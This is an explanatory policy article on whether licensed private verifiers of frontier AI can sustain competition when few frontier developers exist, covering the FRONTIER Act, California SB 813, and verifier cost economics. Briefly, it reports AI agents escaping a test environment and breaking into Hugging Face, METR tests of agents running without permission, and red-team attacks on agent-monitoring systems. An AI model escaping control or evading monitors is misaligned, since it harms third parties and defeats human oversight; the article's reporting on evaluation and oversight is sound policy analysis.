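# Can private AI regulators compete when only a few frontier developers exist?

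## What are regulatory markets, and why does the number of AI developers matter?

In a regulatory market, a government decides what regulation must achieve, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and requires companies to hire one of them. The private regulators write detailed requirements for their clients and check that they comply. Several regulators compete for clients, and supporters rely on that competition to keep regulation cheap and technically up to date. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few and very rich, so a private regulator may find only a handful of possible clients, each much larger than itself.

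Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier developer Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). It had circulated as a preprint since December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives a fuller account, starting from two failings in current AI rules. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Governments therefore leave the detail to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers employed by the companies that will apply the standards. This produces a democratic deficit, because private parties end up deciding how much risk or bias the public should accept. Under a regulatory market, elected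 governments would still choose the goals, and private regulators would look for ways to meet them.

### How the model works

Hadfield and Clark often illustrate regulatory markets with self-driving cars. The government first sets outcomes, which may be metrics, such as a maximum accident rate, or principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. For-profit and non-profit organisations then apply for licences to regulate car companies, and each must show that its approach will achieve those outcomes. The government licenses several of them.

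The law then requires every car company to sign a contract with a licensed regulator of its choice. That regulator might demand access to the data the vehicles produce, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving patterns, and order the company to correct them. Its authority comes partly from the contract and partly from the government, which empowers it to impose requirements and collect fines. A company that finds its regulator slow or expensive can switch to another, but it must always have one.

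The government monitors the results. It might track accidents among each regulator's clients and suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) calls private regulators "regulatory service providers" and explains that, legally, a company in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. The public therefore depends on the government's ability to tell good private regulators from bad ones.

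Private regulation under public supervision already exists in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private membership body, regulates American securities dealers and is supervised by a federal agency. It has no competitor, though, and Hadfield considers competition the essential addition to this model. She also wants several licensed regulators because a government can more credibly threaten to remove one when others remain.

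### What the regulators compete on

Regulatory markets use competition mainly to attract investment in better ways to regulate. It takes research to work out what a developer must do to keep its model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies can recruit the engineers or take the financial risks this requires. A private regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive method can use it to win clients and recover what it spent. Hadfield and Clark hope that safety staff will leave AI companies to found such regulators, and that venture capital will fund several rival methods at once.

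Hadfield and Clark hold that private regulators, unlike sellers in most markets, would not compete on quality, if quality means how well they achieve the public goal. To get and keep a licence, every regulator must show that it achieves the outcome the government has set, so companies would choose among them on cost and efficiency. A regulator that won clients by being lenient would risk losing its licence, and with it all its clients. Its rivals would also have a motive to expose it.

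This argument holds only to the extent that the government can observe the outcome. Car accidents are frequent enough to count, but when a harm is rare or has never happened, officials must judge a regulator by its methods and reasoning, which makes a lax one harder to catch. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. American financial rules relied on these private firms' ratings for decades with little public oversight. Without strong oversight, they conclude, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research on the agency Standard & Poor's, which recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. If licensing fails to hold quality fixed, companies can choose the most lenient regulator, and the competition that was meant to improve methods lowers standards instead.

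### A voluntary version for frontier developers

Policy researcher Dean Ball took the model as a main inspiration for *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but he designed his version for frontier companies and made it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies, each of which would publish technical standards for safety and security. A developer could opt in to one of these bodies, undergo an annual audit and receive a certificate.

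In return, the developer would gain protection from tort liability, meaning civil lawsuits over injury or loss, when other people misuse its models. A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. Under Ball's proposal, developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for instance if a system they were running internally escaped its secure environment and defrauded people. In *putting private governance into action*, a post about the proposal in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball describes broader protection that covers all tort liability in the state concerned. He also says that a developer could withdraw at any time but would then lose the protection.

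Ball wants several private regulators because he expects a single one to grow more complex and costly over time, and because nobody yet knows which methods of oversight will work. He imagines that they would specialise, perhaps with one for start-ups that sell AI agents and another for developers that release their models openly. He adds a collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If the government revokes a private regulator's licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

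Under the voluntary version, a private regulator with no licensed rival could still lose a client, because the client could leave and accept the ordinary risk of being sued. That gives even a monopolist a reason to keep its fees and demands moderate. Developers could not threaten to leave under Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. Anton Leicht, who is otherwise sympathetic to the proposal, argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that developers may leave at the worst possible time, just before deployment, because a company that believes its next system will transform the world may care little about lawsuits afterwards. Leicht adds that the bargain attracts developers only while the liability they escape remains severe.

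Fathom, a non-profit where Ball held a fellowship, has since promoted the voluntary approach. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). "Verifier" is a more general word for an outside body that assesses an AI company, whether or not it also sets requirements. Lawmakers in Congress and several states have taken up versions of the idea, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recounts.

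### Why few clients are a problem

Ball sees the small number of frontier developers as convenient because the state can keep track of them without greatly expanding its own capacity. But it also leaves private regulators with a thin market, meaning one with so few buyers or sellers that losing one affects the prices, terms or survival of the rest. A market with a single buyer is called a monopsony, and one with a few buyers is called an oligopsony. In both, a buyer can influence the price and terms because a seller who refuses them has few, if any, other buyers.

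The number of developers matters to a private regulator because of its fixed costs and client dependence. Fixed costs are those it must pay however many clients it has, such as specialist staff, test suites and secure facilities. Client dependence is the share of its income that comes from one client, which it would lose if that client left.

Suppose a town orders every restaurant to hire a private hygiene inspector. Each inspector needs a laboratory that costs $60,000 a year, and all the restaurants pay the same fee.

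| Restaurants | Inspectors | Clients per inspector | Laboratory cost per client | Income an inspector loses if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 60 | $1,000 | under 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | $60,000 | all of it |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | $20,000 | a third, but there is no rival to leave for |

In the large town, the inspectors compete hard, and none needs to fear angering a restaurant owner. The small town can have either rival inspectors who each depend wholly on one restaurant or a single inspector with no rival. With two inspectors, one would have two clients and the other would have one. Adding an inspector raises both the laboratory cost per restaurant and each inspector's dependence on its clients. A large town can manage both increases because they are spread across hundreds of restaurants.

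Hadfield and Clark write that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, "it will be difficult to sustain a competitive market of ...". They say each regulator needs to have several clients and to be at risk of losing market share, because that risk prompts it to keep investing in better methods. Three companies cannot satisfy both conditions if each hires one regulator, because only one regulator could have two or more clients, and none of its rivals would have more than one. The passage appears in the 2019 preprint and, almost word for word, in the 2026 article, which mentions limits on market share and rules to make switching cheaper as possible safeguards.

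A few lines after the caveat, the paper describes a larger market, in which a government supervises "perhaps five or ten regulators" in place of 1,000 AI companies. If those companies were of equal size, each regulator would have 100 or 200 clients, and losing one would reduce its income by 1% or less. The ratio is similar in the paper's most encouraging precedent, an international programme for auditing makers of medical devices. By August 2018, 14 private auditing organisations in that programme served 2,711 manufacturers, or about 190 each.

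They also expect private regulators to gain scale from abroad. A regulator could get licences in many countries and sell its services in all of them, so the world market would support more regulators than any national one. This works well for products such as facial recognition, their example, if different countries have different suppliers. It helps less with frontier AI, because a developer that sells the same model in every country is still one client, even if the regulator needs more licences to serve it and may have more work to bill for. The number of clients grows only if the world market includes developers that a national scheme would have missed.

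Fixed costs are likely to be high at the frontier too. Leicht points out that governments may treat advanced models as matters of national security and require anyone who inspects them to meet an expensive security standard. A new private regulator would have to pay to meet that standard before signing its first client, which would protect established regulators from competition. Ball's specialist regulators would also have fewer potential clients each, because specialization would divide an already short list.

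### Red-teaming as the worked case

The 2026 article works through only one case in detail, the red-teaming of frontier models, even though the scale caveat might suggest that Hadfield and Clark would keep regulatory markets away from those models. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the aim here is to reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make biological weapons.

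The government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It would then appoint an expert group to decide which companies deserve a licence. At first the group would apply the general principle that a red-teaming company's work must justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use the model to help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and add further requirements or specific metrics as they gained experience.

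The case is well chosen because developers already pay outside organisations for such work, so some demand exists. The authors name METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous behaviour. They predict that licensing would create a market opportunity, and that such groups would either raise much more money from philanthropists or become companies and seek investors. They do not estimate how many developers would buy these services, or how many red-teaming companies the fees could support.

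Philanthropy could ease the shortage of clients, since a verifier with donors can survive the loss of a developer's fees. But it would also weaken the fear of losing clients, which is supposed to drive investment. Outcomes are also hard to observe. Nobody can count biological attacks by the month as officials count car accidents, so the assurance that red-teaming companies will not compete by being lenient rests on the expert group's judgement. The group would have to judge companies that might each depend on one or two developers for most of their income.

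## Which developers would have to hire a private regulator?

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to hire a licensed verifier. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require the richest frontier developers to hire one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Fathom welcomed it as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification and expects it to build a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. California has already enacted an IVO law, *SB 813* (2026, text reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy), but no company has to use it.

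| Measure | Companies covered | Outside check | Who chooses and pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Those that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Yearly audit against the developer's own safety framework | The developer chooses and may pay; the fee cannot depend on the result | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
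| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same computing threshold, with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO | The developer chooses the IVO; the bill sets no fee rule | Introduced July 2026; under revision |
| California SB 813 | Any AI company that wants an assessment | Voluntary assessment by a designated IVO | The client chooses and may pay market rates; the fee cannot depend on the result | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |

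### How the federal thresholds work

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Only those that also meet two financial criteria would need an outside check.

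The tests cover revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, and a company must pass both. For the top tier, the minimums average about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would belong to neither tier, even if its model were the world's most capable.

The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether a company books it as an operating cost or an investment. The list does not include the cost of running finished models for customers. Many data centres do both kinds of work, so a company near the threshold would have some freedom in how it divided their cost.

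The computing test is also ambiguous. A model's total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), but it is unclear from the wording whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original run. If so, many companies that build on large open models would become frontier developers, although the financial tests would keep most of them out of the upper tiers.

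The sponsors intended the list of developers to be short. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A supporter quoted by Representative Obernolte's office praised the spending test for sparing smaller companies federal paperwork.

### What a very large developer would have to buy

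A very large developer would need both an auditor and an IVO. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its published safety framework, and needs relevant expertise but no licence. The IVO judges whether that framework and the company's governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. Its review also covers models the company uses only internally.

The bill defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon such as a pathogen, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

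This closely follows Hadfield and Clark's division of labour, since Congress would state the outcome and each IVO would propose its own way of testing for it. A licence applicant would submit its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would decide on licences, with advice from expert panels. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

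An IVO would have less authority than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. It could not fine its client, and it would recommend corrections rather than order them, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The bill sets out a timetable for each assessment:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least once every six months.
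2. Within 14 days, the developer describes in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including that opinion.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

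The developer would choose its own IVO, because the bill requires it only to "retain" a licensed one. The section that creates this duty has no rule on fees. An earlier section bans payments that depend on the result and bans either party from having a financial interest in the other, but these bans apply to the auditor, not the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, which must require them to report their sources of funding and could include similar bans.

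To get a licence, an IVO must also demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That will be difficult for a body whose clients are all AI companies. The bill charges large developers a fee, but only to fund a public register of them. Without a similar levy for verification, IVOs would have to rely on clients or donors for funding.

Two contracts per developer might support more verifiers than one would, but the bill is unclear on whether a single firm could hold both. That may depend on whether the IVO's contract counts as a financial interest in the developer. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which might bring work to a rival. Specialist firms could earn money as subcontractors without having a developer as a client, although the main IVO would remain responsible for the result.

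IVOs would receive broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct. This removes one barrier to entering the market, since a small verifier could not easily insure against a billion-dollar claim. Ball's proposal instead protects the developer from lawsuits.

### When the market would open

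The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have one year from the date of the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so the duty would be very unlikely to begin sooner than about 18 months after enactment. A company that crossed the threshold later would have 90 days to hire one.

That one-year period starts once a single IVO has a licence and the capacity to accept "an engagement". The bill does not require several IVOs to be ready, or the first to have room for every developer. If no rival obtained a licence during the year, all the very large developers would have to approach the same firm.

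The bill orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the verifier market every year. The study must give the number of licensed IVOs, assess their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry, and recommend ways to protect their independence. The first study would be due one year after enactment, probably before any developer had to sign a contract. It could identify a shortage of IVOs but would contain little evidence about how they behave towards their clients.

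### California's voluntary scheme

Under the final section of SB 813, developers do not have to hire an IVO as a condition of developing or deploying AI, and the law has no computing or revenue threshold. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency then has a year to publish the criteria for designating IVOs. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

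An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates". It must remain free of the company's control and report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, taking account of failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

Companies gain little legal advantage from hiring one of California's IVOs. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Ball relied on much stronger liability protection to attract developers. Demand for IVOs will therefore depend on other motives, such as reassuring customers or insurers.

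Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second measure, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The registry may help clients find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require any more frontier developers to hire one.

### The federal bill and the states

The FRONTIER Act was still far from becoming law at the end of November 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

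Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The July thresholds could also change in the rewrite.

One announced change affects how many clients verifiers might have. The July bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this at closely related state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that under Trahan's November summary, states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

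The new wording would probably let a state require developers below the federal line to hire an IVO, which the original wording would have prevented. Such a requirement would add smaller developers to the market. States might also impose different duties on the same large developers, which would give verifiers more work but no more clients. Even the July version left states free to regulate companies that deploy AI, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

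### Which companies would qualify?

Five companies very probably meet the July thresholds for the top tier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok). Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, and none reports its spending as the bill defines it, so any count involves some guesswork.

Revenue is the easiest part to establish. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, a source told Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). At that rate Anthropic would earn the bill's three-year minimum in about a month. Both companies train some of the most expensive models in the world and would struggle to keep their development spending below $3.3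 billion a year.

Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta earn far more than the minimum. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital spending in 2025 at $410 billion, an average of about $100 billion each. Much of that paid for data centres that serve customers, which may not count as development. But a tenth of that one-year average would be enough to meet the three-year spending test.

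SpaceXAI runs Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026). SpaceXAI's own revenue is less certain, but the bill adds the revenue of affiliates, and its parent, SpaceX, is a large company. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would exclude a parent that owns a developer directly. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and they can still correct it.

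Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also have enough money to qualify, but it is unclear whether each has trained its own model above the computing threshold. Microsoft has built many products on OpenAI's models, so whether it qualifies could depend on how officials treat fine-tuning another company's model. If all three qualify, the top tier would include eight American companies.

Chinese companies could also be on the list. The bill applies to any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, and Alibaba and ByteDance easily meet the revenue test. It is harder to tell from outside whether they meet the other two. An American IVO would also have trouble getting the access to staff, records and systems that the bill requires.

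The lower tier would probably add companies that trail the leaders, plausibly including Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi in China. Public evidence does not show which of them have passed both 10²⁶ operations and $1 billion of spending. Lower-tier companies would need only the yearly audit, so licensed IVOs would gain no clients even if all four qualified.

### Promises without a law

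The likely top-tier companies have already promised some outside checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work within it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

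These promises could give verifiers paid work well before any federal duty begins and help cover their fixed costs. The clients would be almost the same few companies that the FRONTIER Act would cover. A company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could end the arrangement without breaking any law.

### Will the number stay small?

The number of frontier developers may shrink because the industry may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply all the customers more cheaply than several could. Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, and a developer can then sell the same model to any number of people. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training, and one has 100 million customers while the other has 10 million. Training costs the first developer $100 per customer and the second $1,000. The first can charge less or spend more on its next model, and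 either choice should win it more customers.

The effect is stronger because these models are general-purpose. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so its owner can spread one training cost over many industries, while a specialist competitor must recover its costs from one market. If this process continued, the five to eight companies might dwindle to the two or three that Hadfield and Clark feared.

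Developers also pay for the computing power used to produce each answer, so their expenses rise with sales, and the advantage of size is smaller than the example suggests. Followers can also copy published methods or start from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September 2026, Xiaomi claimed that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on a capability index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The leading model that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Customers who are satisfied with the weaker model don't need to pay the leader's price.

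Followers like these may well prevent a monopoly in AI models, but they do much less to enlarge the market for IVOs. A follower succeeds by spending less than the leader, and low spending keeps a company out of the top tier. Dozens of developers could compete while only a handful have to hire an IVO.

The bill makes this harder to correct. It tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that capture developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, accounting for improvements in efficiency, but it only lets the Under Secretary raise them. If a company learned to build a dangerous model for $500 million, Congress would have to pass a new law to bring the company into even the lower tier.

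The thresholds are fixed in dollars and operations, so more companies will cross them as models grow and costs rise, unless the Under Secretary raises the limits. Several more technology companies might reach $10 billion of AI development spending in three years. Even if the top tier doubled to 16 companies, that would be fewer than the roughly 190 manufacturers each auditing organisation serves in the medical-device programme.

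## How many rival verifiers can a handful of developers support?

A verifier stays in business only if its fees cover its fixed costs and the cost of serving each client. The number of rival verifiers that the five likely top-tier developers could support therefore depends on how much a frontier evaluation costs and how much of that a verifier must spend before signing its first client.

### What does a frontier evaluation need?

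A verifier pays for most of these things whether it has one client or ten.

| What a verifier needs | Fixed or per client | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Mostly fixed | The team must be in place before a model arrives; time spent inside one developer is a cost of that client |
| Test suites | Fixed | The same tests work on every developer's models until the models outgrow them |
| Human baselines | Fixed | A few skilled people attempt each task, and their results serve for every model |
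| Computing power | Mostly per client | The verifier must run the tests again on each new model |
| Secure premises and systems | Fixed | A breach could expose any client's secrets |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment that needed nearly all of the frontier developers. It examined whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start running on their own, without anyone's knowledge or permission, and covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Once METR had built its benchmarks, adding a fourth company presumably cost much less than assessing the first.

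Test suites quickly become too easy for new models. METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete, judged by how long the same task takes a skilled person. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR could not determine the limit of the model's abilities because it had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

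Longer tasks make human baselines more expensive. Suppose a verifier pays three programmers $100 an hour to attempt each of 100 tasks. If each task takes 12 hours, the baselines cost $360,000. If each takes 200 hours, they cost $6 million. The verifier will have to pay for new baselines when models can do those tasks too.

Cybersecurity tests can also be expensive to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value once the software's maker fixed it.

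Computing costs rise with the number and complexity of the models tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons when evaluators test a system of many agents instead of a single model. A verifier then needs more runs to get a dependable answer.

Verifiers seldom publish what their runs cost. One figure comes from an investigation rather than a routine evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated without pay and ran models using $400,000 of credit from OpenAI. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gave that figure at a panel discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026).

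The labour that one client requires varies widely. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. One METR employee did the first, and one from METR and one from Redwood did the second. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger pilot at OpenAI, with six evaluators over four months. If all six worked full time, that is two person-years of labour. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and at that rate the pilot would have cost about $1 million in pay.

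A verifier has to hire these people before it has a contract, because the work comes too quickly to recruit for each job. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Apollo Research told applicants for one job that they would evaluate models from the major developers every couple of weeks. Much of a verifier's labour is therefore a fixed cost, even though each hour goes to a particular client.

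A verifier also needs several kinds of specialist. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could leave out some of those fields, but it would need people who understand pathogens, cyberattacks and runaway AI agents, and others who can judge a company's governance.

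Verifiers must also pay for security. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026 and later probed its public systems, and METR brought in consultants to investigate. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. State bodies face the same expense. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in October 2026 on security changes to its own frontier evaluations and on the work that remained. The kind of national-security standard Leicht foresees would add to the expense.

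A new verifier can get some of its testing software free, including Inspect, a widely used set of evaluation tools from UK AISI, and Hawk, METR's platform for running tests at large scale. Shared test facilities could cut fixed costs further. But a new verifier still has to hire staff, and a test with public answers is of little use once developers have trained their models on those answers.

### Who does this work now, and who pays?

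METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and fewer than 50 in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its profile in Impala's database of non-profits, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, lists an annual operating budget of about $8.2 million, which is probably too low because METR has grown so much since.

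Almost all of METR's money comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and a little comes from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies, so its budget understates what its work costs.

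Apollo Research, by contrast, has moved toward commercial funding. In December 2024 it was a non-profit seeking recurring commitments of at least $1 million from philanthropists, and it said fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a public purpose, saying that demand for its evaluations was growing too fast to meet as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Philanthropists still support its governance work and some of its research, while a separate team builds tools for monitoring AI agents, initially for companies that develop or use the most advanced agents.

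The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds UK AISI, and plans to give it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). UK AISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a public body and would be unlikely to apply for an American licence.

Commercial firms have begun to enter the market. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to place staff inside Anthropic. Vals AI, a start-up that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. EquiStamp builds tests to order. Two non-profits also evaluate models: Redwood Research, which specialises in the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and Transluce.

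That makes perhaps half a dozen plausible candidates for an IVO licence, but few of them could take on a whole frontier developer now, because their experience covers different parts of the job. METR would have to change its funding policy before it could charge a developer, or persuade donors to pay for work that the law requires of very rich companies. If METR did the work for free, verifiers that need fees would find it hard to compete.

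Some of these organisations have found income outside the small group of developers. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a Washington office in response to growing interest from the US government, and METR already has its European contract. Customers like these make a verifier less dependent on any one developer, but they do not increase the number of developers it can verify.

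### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Five developers must each hire one verifier and pay it $20 million a year. A verifier has fixed costs of $30 million, and serving each client costs it another $5 million. Every client therefore contributes $15 million towards the fixed costs:

clients needed to break even = fixed costs ÷ (fee − cost per client), rounded up

With fixed costs of $30 million, a verifier needs two clients to break even, so five developers can support two verifiers. One would have three clients and a profit of $15 million, while the other would have two clients and no profit.

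| Fee per developer | Fixed costs | Clients needed | Verifiers that can survive | Income lost if one client leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $30m | 2 | 2 | a third or a half |
| $20m | $60m | 4 | 1 | a fifth |
| $40m | $30m | 1 | 5 | all of it |

If fixed costs double, each verifier needs four clients, and the number that can survive falls from two to one. If fees double instead, each client contributes $35 million, and five verifiers can survive with one client each. All five verifiers in the last row make a profit, but any of them would close if its only client left.

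If three verifiers share five developers, at least one verifier will have only a single client, and it can cover its fixed costs only if that client pays $35 million. Adding a third verifier therefore requires the fee to rise by 75%. At that fee, the market could support five verifiers, one for each developer.

The assumed fixed cost of $30 million is more than three times METR's budget of $8.2 million and well under half of UK AISI's. Neither budget is an exact comparison, because METR's leaves out the computing power it gets for free and UK AISI's also pays for a good deal of research. If a verifier could manage on fixed costs of $8 million, one client paying $20 million would support it comfortably, and five verifiers could survive without higher fees. But $8 million seems optimistic for a body that must review a developer's safeguards, governance and internal models every six months.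 The costs of a licensed IVO are unknown, and the number of verifiers that developers can support depends heavily on them.

### Why a second verifier may need more than twice as many clients

The fee in the example stays at $20 million however many verifiers there are, which is a generous assumption. Suppose the verifier with three clients cuts its fee to $18 million and its rival has to match it. The larger verifier still makes $9 million a year, but the smaller one loses $4 million a year and eventually closes. The survivor can then raise its fee again.

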